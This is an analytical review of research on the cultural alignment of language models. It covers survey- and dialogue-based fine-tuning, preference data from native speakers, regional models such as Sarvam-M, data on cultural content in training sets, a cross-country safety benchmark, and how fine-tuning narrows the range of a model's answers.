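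Each description also has an agreement level, which is the share of comments in its cluster that supported it. The level is 0.8 for the custom that Norwegians eat sweets only on Saturdays, which means that 80% of those comments supported the description, not that 80% of Norwegians follow the custom. When comments conflicted, the summarising model was instructed to keep only the dominant opinion.

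The models trained first on the descriptions, then on practical questions and answers built from 2,000 descriptions they had handled badly. GPT-4 judged whether their answers to new questions reflected the underlying custom. The score of one model, Mixtral, rose only from 66.9 to 68.7 after preference training. Two human judges compared 50 pairs of answers, preferring the trained model's in 36% of cases and rating 49% as ties. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that judging was difficult partly because the judges did not come from the groups described.

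They also ran the same model on a reasoning test that Americans and Indians had labelled separately. Its score fell from 59.9 to 56.3 on the American labels and from 60.8 to 55.4 on the Indian ones. A version without preference training improved slightly on both.

### Conversations between invented people

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with CultureLLM, turned survey answers into conversations to get more varied data. It had GPT-3.5 play both Lily, who comes from an English-speaking culture, and a partner such as Abdul, who represents Arabic culture. The conversations started with 4,100 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's global surveys. The prompt included the survey answer from Abdul's culture and instructed GPT-3.5 to keep to it when playing him. Without that instruction, Abdul's opinions contradicted those of Arab respondents.

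GPT-4 then extracted the opinions about Abdul's culture and discarded any that were off topic or contradicted the survey. After a program removed near-duplicates, 41,000 examples remained for eight cultures. The fine-tuned models learned to give the survey answer with a reason that GPT-3.5 had made up. For example, one answer was to strongly agree with making one's parents proud, because pleasing one's elders shows respect.

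CulturePark's main evaluation used moderation tests like CultureLLM's, which are weak evidence of cultural values. In a smaller experiment, 24 people learned about a culture by chatting with either a CulturePark model or GPT-4, then took an exam based on Hofstede's questionnaire. The CulturePark users came closer to the national scores, with an average distance of 176, compared with 216 for the GPT-4 users. But only two people used each model for each culture, participants could do well on the exam by learning a national average, and no one from the culture judged their answers.

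*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) moves further from surveys by training on simulated everyday encounters. GPT-4 adapted scenes to China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, for example by moving a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Llama 3.1 70B then played both people in each scene. The country label determined the characters' names, the setting and a prompt that described the country's Hofstede scores and its place on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Llama attempted each of the 1,056 scenes twice, and 509 conversations remained after GPT-4 filtered them for quality and cultural fit.

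Smaller models learned to write each speaker's next turn and to state the intention behind it, with a cultural reason where one applied. In one scene, a security guard in a Chinese shopping mall offers to walk a tourist to the toilet. The generated explanation is that he is being respectful because the tourist is older, as is customary in Chinese culture, though a guard in any country might do the same. The generated intentions included a cultural reason in 53% of cases for Mexico, 45% for China and 30% for the United Kingdom. Differences between the scenes may account for some of this gap, but a model that treated British behaviour as the norm from which Mexican behaviour departs would also be expected to produce it.

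The researchers tested seven models on 44 World Values Survey questions, using 1,000 personas per country. The table shows the KL divergence from the real answers (lower is better) and the share of individual respondents' answers that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | KL before | KL after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.511 | 31.6% | 39.7% |
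| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.608 | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.593 | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 | 0.488 | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 | 32.7% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.608 | 0.603 | 32.7% | 33.7% |

Real people's survey answers are a better standard than another model's opinion. But Qwen2.5 7B, the best model before training, got slightly worse with training. Even after training, the other models did worse than Qwen had without it. The conversations seem to have helped weaker models narrow the gap.

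For Llama 3.1 8B, the social content did matter. Training on conversations about mathematics reduced the divergence only to 0.582, and conversations about facts from Wikipedia left it at 0.601. But none of these controls tests a model on a different country from the one it was trained on. A model trained on German conversations might have improved just as much on Japanese answers. Cao and colleagues mostly found this kind of result when they put the wrong country in their prompts.

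### Answers rated by native speakers

Preference data lets people from a culture influence training directly. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fit local expectations. The culture label comes from the culture in the question and the raters' background, and "Arab" covers every Arab country.

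Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters did most of the rating. Nine others rated a sample and largely agreed with them, partly because the researchers had left out topics that divide people, such as whether security concerns about the niqab (a face veil) are exaggerated.

For each question, the highest- and lowest-rated answers formed a training pair. In DPO, the method that Guo and colleagues mainly used, the loss for a pair is

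loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a pair rated 9 and 2 counts the same as a pair rated 6 and 5.

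The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after training, on 150 test questions per culture.

| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models with little cultural knowledge hardly benefit. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, but Llama started almost as low on Chinese culture and made the largest gain, 29%. The cultural content of the training data may not explain all of the gains. In Arabic, a translated set of general preferences raised Llama's score to 3.88, as much as the cultural data did. In Chinese, Llama scored only 4.16 with the general data, lower than with the cultural data.

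GPT-4o gave these scores by comparing each answer with a human reference. Its ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers, so it was a reasonable substitute for them here. This doesn't show that it could also replace them on the divisive questions the researchers left out.

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) splits "Arab" into 22 countries. In its data, the preferred behaviour on alcohol ranges from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. But Gemini turned material from travel blogs, embassies' travel recommendations and CultureBank into the pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour, which means that much of this "preference" data began as advice to foreigners.

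After training, the cultural score of Jais, a small Arabic-focused model, rose from 3.40 to 4.24 out of 5 in Arabic. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3.13 to 3.49. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.87 without this training, so the method's value for large commercial models is unclear. A language model gave all of these scores, as in *Pragyaan* (2025), a similar project for Indian languages.

### Why talk about a culture records stereotypes

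Zhou and colleagues argue that mining online talk about cultures can only produce stereotypes. They object to any statement of the form "in group X, belief Y is accepted". Their argument depends on the difference between a habit and a remark about it. People from the American Midwest who ask for a "pop" instead of a "soda" give a small sign of where they come from, while people who write that Midwesterners say "pop" show what they believe about Midwesterners. That belief is part of the writer's own culture, and the writer could be from anywhere. Thousands of such remarks record how their writers see other groups, often when something has surprised them.

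A stereotype in this sense can be true, and Zhou and colleagues do not consider the data useless. They point out that the data leave out customs nobody remarks on, and that a belief can persist after the facts behind it have changed. For example, Pittsburgh's reputation for being unpretentious comes from its industrial working class, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

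CultureBank's design makes both problems worse. Llama 2 was instructed to keep what was distinctive about a group and exclude behaviour common to many cultures. Fischer and Schwartz found that people in most countries largely agree about which values matter, so a model trained only on differences would learn an exaggerated picture of how much countries differ. The quality check on 200 descriptions tested whether related information appeared online, not whether the descriptions were accurate, so a popular stereotype would pass easily.

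### Self-descriptions and observed behaviour

The objection still partly applies when members of a group describe their own culture. A Norwegian who writes that Norwegians eat sweets on Saturdays probably knows more about it than a tourist, but is still generalising about millions of people and may be repeating a cliché. The raters in *CARE* also judged what their culture expects, not what they would do themselves. Their judgements are better evidence than a stranger's comment, though, because they can reject false claims and recognise customs that outsiders never mention. Native speakers knew the answers to at least 87% of the questions about social norms and everyday common sense without looking anything up.

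The objection does not apply to people who report only on themselves. When a survey respondent in Egypt says that religion is very important to her, she is not making a claim about Egyptians. Researchers draw conclusions about the group later, by counting the answers. Self-reports can still be wrong, because people may misremember or give the answer that sounds best.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) reports a survey of 200 people in five countries that covered both what they would do in a situation and what most people would consider appropriate. A dataset with both answers could show where people's own choices differ from what they believe their group's norms are.

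A record of observed behaviour, such as what people buy or how they greet each other, is not a statement about a group either, but the same problem arises when someone has to decide which behaviour is cultural and what it means. Zhou and colleagues describe research on Asian American high-school students who imitated a foreign speaker's style of English. The students might do this to accommodate an immigrant parent or to mock someone in front of a friend, and a reader could not tell which from a transcript without the context.

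Generated dialogues look like records of real behaviour, but a model invented them. If a model is given a prompt saying that China is highly hierarchical and writes a deferential employee, the scene repeats a generalisation about Chinese people as a story. Zhou and colleagues' argument therefore applies to these dialogues as well as to online posts.

### When a model writes the training data

Chakraborty and colleagues say that one of the two main ways to build cultural datasets is to generate them with language models, usually with human input or existing sources. This can become circular. Suppose a model relies on American ideas of Japan when it writes scenes set there, and another model, trained on much of the same internet text, approves them. A smaller model is then trained on the scenes, and a fourth model gives the smaller model a high score. That score is evidence that the models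 agree with each other, but it doesn't show that any of them is right about Japan.

Datasets are also built from one another, so a TikTok comment about Morocco could pass through Llama 2, Mixtral and Gemini before it reaches an Arabic model as a Moroccan preference.

Evidence from outside the models can break this circularity. CulturePark takes its opinions from survey answers, though not the reasons for them, and the cultural-learning study tests its models against real survey respondents. That test may not be fully independent, because the Inglehart–Welzel map in the prompts is built from World Values Survey answers, and some of the gain could come from survey information passed on through the dialogues. The gain also depended on which model wrote the conversations. When Qwen2.5 32B replaced Llama 3.1 70B, fewer conversations passed the filter, and Llama 3.1 8B's divergence fell only to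 0.562.

Human checking can remove errors. Liang and colleagues used two or three reviewers for each country, who rejected 15% of the English candidates. The researchers describe this review only for the test data. If the training pairs had the same error rate, about 2,400 of the 15,530 English pairs would be wrong.

Checking examples one by one cannot correct their proportions. Suppose 60% of a country's families follow one wedding custom and 40% another, but a model writes about the more common one in 95% of its scenes. If every scene is accurate, reviewers have no reason to reject any, and the less common custom remains at 5% of the data. To fix this, someone would have to know the real shares and add or remove scenes to match them. Reviewers also cannot add a custom the model never wrote about unless they write new examples.

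Reviewers may also disagree about what is accurate. In the cultural-learning study, two people from each country checked the intentions in five conversations. They accepted 92% of the cultural explanations for Japan but 61% for Germany. Reviewers sometimes gave the same material opposite verdicts, with one calling it an excellent example and the other calling it impossible for the culture, and a vote between two people cannot settle such a disagreement. One reviewer pointed out that their judgement reflected only their own region.

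More reviewers would help, especially if they also wrote the examples. But Chakraborty and colleagues found only 13 papers proposing a system that keeps people involved. The Community Alignment dataset, which *PLURAL* (2026) uses for comparison, does have preferences from a larger group of 3,500 raters, though they come from only five countries.

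## Models built for one country or language region

The methods described so far start with a finished model and adjust it with culturally labelled examples. Some governments and companies instead build models for one country or language. They expect that a model trained on far more local text will suit local people better, in its values as well as its grammar.

### How developers build a regional model

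Adapting a foreign open-weight model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested six Indian models in *Fluent but Foreign*. Five build on Llama, Gemma or Mistral, and the sixth, Krutrim-2, seems to have been trained from scratch. Developers who start from a foreign model can change it at four points, though few projects change it at all four.

1. They extend the vocabulary. A model trained mostly on English splits Hindi words into many short fragments. If new entries let it write a sentence in 30 fragments instead of 60, it needs half as many steps.
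2. They continue pre-training on local text, usually mixed with English so that the model keeps its earlier skills. GoTo and Indosat, two Indonesian companies, did this to Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with the research programme AI Singapore.
3. They fine-tune on instructions in the local language. Local speakers can write these, but translating an English set is quicker. The makers of the Hindi models Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied on machine translation, with little original Hindi material (6,000 WikiHow articles, for example). Translated instructions may bring in the assumptions of the people who wrote the English originals.
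4. They run preference training on local people's judgements, like the native speakers' ratings in *CARE*.

### Why governments and firms pay for them

Governments increasingly see foreign models as an issue of digital sovereignty, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. They worry that public services and employers will come to depend on systems with another society's norms built in, and some fund "sovereign" models in response. The Japanese internet company Rakuten developed one such model, Rakuten AI 3.0, as part of GENIAC, a government programme. It released the model in March 2026 and presented it as Japan's largest high-performance model. In India, Sarvam AI released a 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages the same year.

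Developers also market these models as culturally aware. Nanda's developers, for example, want to "usher in a culturally-aware AI era" for Hindi speakers. But a model can reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers even if its answers reflect entirely foreign opinions, so success at one aim is no evidence of success at the other.

### Do Indian models give Indian answers?

Agarwal and colleagues compared the six Indian models with six global ones, including GPT-4o and several of the models that the Indian ones are built on. They used India and the United States as the comparison populations throughout.

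Agarwal and colleagues first placed Indian and global models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, using the same ten survey questions as Tao and colleagues. With an ordinary English prompt, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was. They conclude that an American respondent is a better proxy for Indian values than these models, though their calculation compares national averages on two dimensions, not individual people. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20% closer to India and the Indian models only 6%.

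The second test used 94 questions from international opinion surveys on which Indians and Americans differ clearly. For each question, the researchers calculated which country the model leaned towards:

lean = [d(model, US) − d(model, India)] / d(India, US)

Here d is the distance between two answer distributions. The result is 1 if the model's answers match India's exactly, −1 if they match those of the United States exactly, and 0 if they are equally far from both. One question asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country.

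| Answer | India | United States | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Refused | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |

These rounded figures give a lean of about −0.7, but Sarvam-M does not represent American opinion well either. Its distance from the United States is about four-fifths of the distance between India and the United States, because it is far more certain than Americans are. A developer might not want a perfect match, since a model that reproduced Indian opinion would favour military rule in more than half of its answers to this question.

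Across all 94 questions, Sarvam-M's average lean was −0.22, further towards the United States than that of the Mistral model it was built from. No Indian model leaned significantly towards India when the questions were in English. In Hindi, two of them leaned slightly towards India, Aryabhatta by 0.07 and Gajendra by 0.04.

The other two tests were about customs. On factual questions, every model did better on American culture than on Indian culture, but the American questions may have been easier. Comparing each Indian model with its foreign base avoids that problem.

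| Base model → Indian model | Correct on 46 Indian questions | Correct on 20 American questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Agarwal and colleagues report all four changes on the Indian questions as statistically significant. But they asked each question 120 times, and repeating a question doesn't provide evidence about other questions. Aryabhatta's gain amounts to about one question out of 46, and Gajendra's loss to about six. The largest change came in a test of etiquette, in which Sarvam-M judged 35% of 29 Indian scenarios correctly, compared with 61% for its base model. In one scenario, a dinner guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. The base model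 recognised this, but Sarvam-M did not.

These losses may reflect weaker instruction training rather than knowledge of India erased by training on Indian text. The comparison used instruction-trained versions of the base models and counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so a model from a small project with weaker instruction data could lose points for format alone. Airavata and Gajendra scored near chance on etiquette even when the prompt stated the relevant rule, which suggests that they had trouble with the task itself.

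Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indians write short essays about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking for leave. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey, were not Indian. However, for festivals, it suggested Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is how Americans might celebrate their own Independence Day.

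Telling Sarvam-M, an Indian model, that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still described them in stock phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Essays written with Sarvam-M's help were more similar to essays written without AI than those written with GPT-4o's help, but the difference, though real, was very small. The average similarity score was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with Sarvam-M when it was told that the user was Indian.

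### Fluency and fit with national opinion

*Multilingual != Multicultural*, a study from the University of Oxford, tested whether language models match national opinion more closely as they get better at a language. They should if training on more text in a language also teaches a model its speakers' values. The study used three sizes of Gemma 2 and three generations of OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Danish and Dutch are useful because each is spoken mainly in one country.

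The researchers never named a country in their prompts. They asked a model to imagine surveying ten people on a topic and to write their replies, and used another model to label each reply as for or against. They then correlated the share in favour on each topic with the share in real surveys. A correlation of 1 would mean that the topics had the same order of support in the model's replies as in the population.

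Gemma models with better language skills also had a better fit in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. Danish and Portuguese showed no clear relationship, and in Dutch the more capable models fitted worse. With three models per family, these trends could easily reflect other differences between the models. The best correlations were only about 0.4.

The study also compared how closely the models matched local and American opinion. Five of the six models were closer to American views than to local ones when they wrote in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Using the local language alone was therefore an unreliable way to get local values, though it didn't always produce American ones.

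A model's consistency, meaning how similar its views were when the researchers repeated the questions, predicted its fit better than language ability did. Part of this is arithmetic. Random variation in two sets of scores limits how strongly they can correlate, roughly as follows:

highest possible correlation = √(consistency of the model × consistency of the survey)

If a model's consistency were 0.25 and the survey's were 0.80, the model would score only about 0.45 even if its underlying answers were exactly right. So some of the poor fit may be noise, which more local text would not necessarily reduce.

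*MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written in 11 language groups and found that models with strong multilingual performance could still have large gaps in their factual knowledge of culture. Letting the models look up information helped only a little, and unevenly.

### How much culture the training data contains

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, looked for the cause in training data. They used a Cohere model to tag 5.6 million samples from public training sets. The tags recorded whether a text had cultural content, what kind, and which place the text was about.

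About 65% of the web pages used for pre-training had cultural content, compared with 12% of a large instruction dataset, 18% of a preference dataset and under 1% of a reasoning dataset. Sahu and colleagues call this drop a funnel and attribute much of it to subject matter. Mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged instruction data and 89% of the reasoning data.

The drop is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The tagger read whole web pages, but in the later data it read only the prompts, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival or a country than a one-line request. The tags are also rough. Agreement between the model and the majority of human annotators on whether a text was cultural, and in what way, ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi, where 1 is perfect. The annotators often disagreed with each other too.

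To see what multilingual data adds, the researchers started with the English data in each set and then added the other languages. As they did, the number of places kept rising, but the share of cultural content levelled off. Cohere's August 2026 summary, *The Culture Funnel*, concludes that developers need to choose cultural material deliberately. For example, about 68% of the Aya dataset, which volunteers wrote in many languages, has cultural content. Translation cannot have the same effect, because a mathematics problem about an American shop is still about an American shop when translated into Swahili.

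Text in the local language can also be about another country. In the web data, Spain accounts for 32% of the places in Spanish-language cultural texts and Mexico for 13%, although Mexico has far more people. Portuguese texts are mostly about Brazil (74%), and Arabic ones are most often about Egypt (19%). A developer who adds Spanish-language pages to the training data for a model meant for Mexicans will therefore add a good deal of text about Spain.

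India was the most common place in both the web data and the instruction data, partly because the researchers took the same number of pages from every language except English, and India has many languages. Even so, this suggests that the weak results for Indian models are not simply due to a lack of text about India. Who wrote the text may matter more, but the tags do not record that.

### Safe because they did not understand

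Weak comprehension can distort tests of regional models and even make a model look good. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading global models in ten countries and 27 local models in nine of them. The United States had no separate local group. One part contains harmful requests that are set in a particular country and that a model should refuse. The other hides a cultural mistake in an ordinary request. For example, a user in Türkiye might mention throwing away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful, while asking for help with something else. Two native speakers per country chose the final scenarios.

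A model can avoid giving a harmful answer by refusing, or by producing something irrelevant or incoherent. Choi and colleagues counted these separately.

| Model | Country | Harmful answers | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refusals | Cultural mistakes noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 0% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 7.0% |
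| EXAONE-236B | South Korea | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% | 30.0% |

CroissantLLM gave the smallest share of harmful answers of these four models, but it probably understood few of the requests, since it has only 1.3 billion parameters and scored below chance on a general knowledge test in French. Seven local models gave harmful answers less than 35% of the time, and for four of them, failures to respond sensibly outnumbered refusals. Sarvam-105B is a clear exception, with more refusals than such failures.

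Among the 27 local models, those with a larger share of incoherent answers tended to have a smaller share of harmful ones (correlation −0.81). Choi and colleagues point out that this is partly because an answer cannot be in both categories.

Most local models detected fewer than 15% of the cultural mistakes. The best, EXAONE-236B, detected 30%, while the global models averaged 60% on the same Korean scenarios. Size explains some of the gap, since local models above 50 billion parameters averaged 13.8% and those below 10 billion averaged 1.1%. General ability does not explain all of it. The Korean model A.X-K1 scored within about two points of GPT-5.4 on the knowledge test in Korean, but detected 7% of the mistakes, while GPT-5.4 detected 75%. Foreign models can also do poorly. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 11.5% across the ten countries, and Mistral Large 3, from a French company, detected 11%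 in France and 32% in the United States.

The test measures whether a model mentions a custom without being asked about it, as well as whether it has learned the custom. When the researchers asked the global models about the same customs directly, recognition rose from 50% to 83%, though the direct questions were also shorter. Local models may likewise have learned more customs than they mention. The benchmark does not compare local models with the models they were built from, so it does not show whether local training helped.

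### What could explain the weak results

Translated instructions are one possible cause. Sahu and colleagues translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages and fine-tuned a small multilingual model on the part with cultural content. Its score on etiquette rose by only 0.2 points, and its score on everyday cultural knowledge fell by 0.8. A second experiment kept all the data and added the tags as labels. Compared with training on the same data unlabelled, this raised the etiquette score by 8 points and lowered the knowledge score by 1, a loss that Cohere's summary leaves out. Neither experiment compared the translated instructions with a matching set by native writers, so neither shows how much translation was to blame. Aya, one of the global models in the Indian comparison, has a sizeable amount of original multilingual data and still leaned towards American opinion.

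Regional models may also inherit preferences from the foreign models they build on. Sarvam-M's resemblance to Mistral fits this explanation, but Krutrim-2 leaned strongly towards the United States too, and it apparently had no foreign base. Inherited weights therefore cannot be the only cause. Foreign preferences could also come from web text or translated instructions. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the web text used in pre-training. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments give more support to instructions as the source, because most of the change in values they observed happened early in fine-tuning.

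Studies disagree on whether Chinese models reflect Chinese values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that American and Chinese models reflected the values of the countries where they were developed, and that the language of the prompt generally made no significant difference. Luther and Brown found that DeepSeek's models were further from China than from any other country they compared. The first study scored responses to debate statements and the second used a questionnaire, so the results may depend on the test used.

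A third possibility is that the tests measure the wrong thing. A model that accurately reflected Hindi speakers in northern cities could score badly against an average for all of India. This might explain some of the poor results on the map and the opinion questions, but it doesn't easily explain why Sarvam-M missed the meaning of a left hand at dinner or named pizza as a favourite food.

The evidence best supports the view that no single one of these explanations accounts for everything. We can't tell from these studies how much each contributes, because none of them trained the same base model on native and translated instruction sets of equal size and quality, then compared the results with figures for particular groups of Indians as well as for the whole country.

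## How cultural fine-tuning narrows the range of answers

Most of the reported gains from cultural fine-tuning are rises in a score for how closely a model's answers match people's. A model can raise such a score simply by varying its answers less. Suppose 60% of a group say yes to a question and 40% say no. A model that always says yes matches a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time has exactly the group's answer distribution, but it matches a random member only

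0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

or 52% of the time. Answering in true proportion never does better than always giving the modal answer, and it does equally well only if every option that people chose is equally popular.

Many scores give partial credit for near misses, and then the best single answer is the median, the middle answer when all responses are sorted along the scale. For example, suppose 40% of a population strongly agree, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree, and that a match scores 1 and each step away loses a third of a point. Always answering "agree" scores 0.73 on average, always answering "strongly agree" scores 0.67, and answering in the population's own proportions scores 0.64.

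Some scoring methods leave out disagreement within a culture. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses each culture's majority vote as that culture's answer to a question, so a model with one answer per question can get a perfect score.

Ziaei found the same problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn more reward. The reward for an answer was the share of people in the country who had given it. A model therefore earns the most by always giving the most common answer, not by reproducing how opinion divides. The accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, while the standard deviation of its answers fell from 73% of the human figure to 21%.

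### Six models before and after training

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured both accuracy and variety. They used 31 World Values Survey questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and politics, and covered 14 countries, including Nigeria, Morocco, Uruguay and New Zealand. They fine-tuned six open-weight models of four to nine billion parameters on the answers of 20 people per country, then tested them on the answers of 80 others to the same questions. Each prompt gave a persona's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

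The two scores use the same measure of similarity, S:

alignment = average of S(model's answer as person p, p's own answer)

diversity = average of 1 − S(model's answer as person p, model's answer as person r)

In the second formula, p and r come from different countries. For a question with k ordered options, S is 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1), where a and b are the option numbers of the two answers. For other questions, S is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Zhang and colleagues multiply both scores by 100.

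Alignment rose for every model, by 1.7 points (Gemma 2) to 11.9 points (Mistral). Diversity was at least 17.5 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterward, compared with 37.9 for real people. The table shows the models trained on all 14 countries. "Options used" is the average number of different answers a model gave to a question, and the last two columns show how often the model gave the most common human answer.

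| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used before | Options used after | Most common answer before | Most common answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 40.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 40.6% | 55.6% |
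| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 38.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 | 40.2% | 54.8% |
| Real people | 37.9 | | 3.61 | | 50.0% | |

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of each model without the American and Australian answers. These versions lost about as much diversity, and Gemma 2's score fell to 0.5.

Even before fine-tuning, the models with more diverse answers had lower alignment (correlation −0.91, though with only six models). We would expect this from the 60/40 arithmetic if the extra variety did not match real differences between people.

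The diversity score weights disagreements by size. On a four-point scale, two answers one step apart count as a third of a full disagreement, so a score of 10 could mean that 30% of pairs differ by one step. The low scores therefore don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that a model has a chance of over 90% of giving identical answers to people from different cultures.

### The answer that models settle on

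Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models anchor to the majority's answer, and that both trained versions choose it more often than people do. But in their table, both versions of Gemma 2 chose it less often than people did (50%), as did the version of Qwen3 trained without American and Australian data (45.8%).

The rates are also much too low for majority anchoring to be the whole explanation, since a model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%. After training, the models mostly stopped varying their answers, but they often settled on a less common human answer. Gemma 2, for example, gave practically one answer per question, and that answer was the most common human one less than half the time.

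One question, about how often people attend religious services, has seven options. Most of the trained models' answers were the last option, which 39% of people had chosen. But Qwen3, trained without the American and Australian data, mostly gave the first option, which 6% had chosen.

On ordered scales, models sometimes moved towards the middle. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all of the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. Always answering "somewhat" would have earned a higher alignment score, because more than half of the respondents chose it, which makes it the median. Zhang and colleagues suggest that "not very much" is a safe choice because it is close to most people's answers, but the higher score for "somewhat" seems to point to another cause, perhaps a tendency to pick options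 in a certain position.

The paper's warning about minorities also needs qualifying. The main text reports that fine-tuning severely damaged the models' fit with a particular Nigerian persona across all model families, with Qwen2.5's alignment, for example, falling from 51.5 to 37.6. In the appendix, however, three of the six models improved after training on all 14 countries.

| Model | Before | All 14 countries | Without the US and Australia |
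|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.6 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.5 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.4 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.9 | 47.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 42.5 | 38.2 |

All six declined in the last column, which is odd because those versions were still trained on Nigerian answers. The table covers the Nigerian groups that the models matched worst. Choosing these groups makes harm easier to find, so the figures are weak evidence about Nigerians in general.

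### Whether the human figure is a fair target

The human diversity score of 37.9 includes disagreement within countries as well as between them. For a question without ordered options, the chance that two people from different countries disagree splits exactly, as the variance does:

1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ = ½(1 − Σ pᵢ²) + ½(1 − Σ qᵢ²) + ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of people in the two countries who choose option i. The first two terms on the right give the chance that two people from the same country disagree, averaged over both countries. Only the last term depends on how the countries differ. If one country splits 60/40 and the other 40/60, the first two terms add up to 0.48 and the last is 0.04, so nearly all of the disagreement would remain if the countries were identical.

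A model that gave each country's most common answer would leave out disagreement within each country. In this example, its two answers would always differ, so its diversity score would be 100, compared with 52 for people. If both countries split 60/40 in the same direction, the model would score 0 and people would score 48. In both cases, the model gives the correct most common answers, but its diversity score is far from the human score.

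Zhang and colleagues made this problem worse by setting the temperature to zero, so that each model always gave its most likely answer. Most survey simulations use 0.7, according to Czolgowski and Iyasele. At zero, even a model that had learned every group's answer distribution perfectly would give only one answer per group. The models' diversity should therefore be compared with the diversity of the real groups' most common answers, which the paper does not report. The fall in diversity is still real, since the same setting was used before training, but it is unknown how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

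A persona gives a model only limited information about a person. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that a model cannot distinguish between people with identical demographic profiles, however much they differ in other ways. Its best guess is therefore the same answer for all of them.

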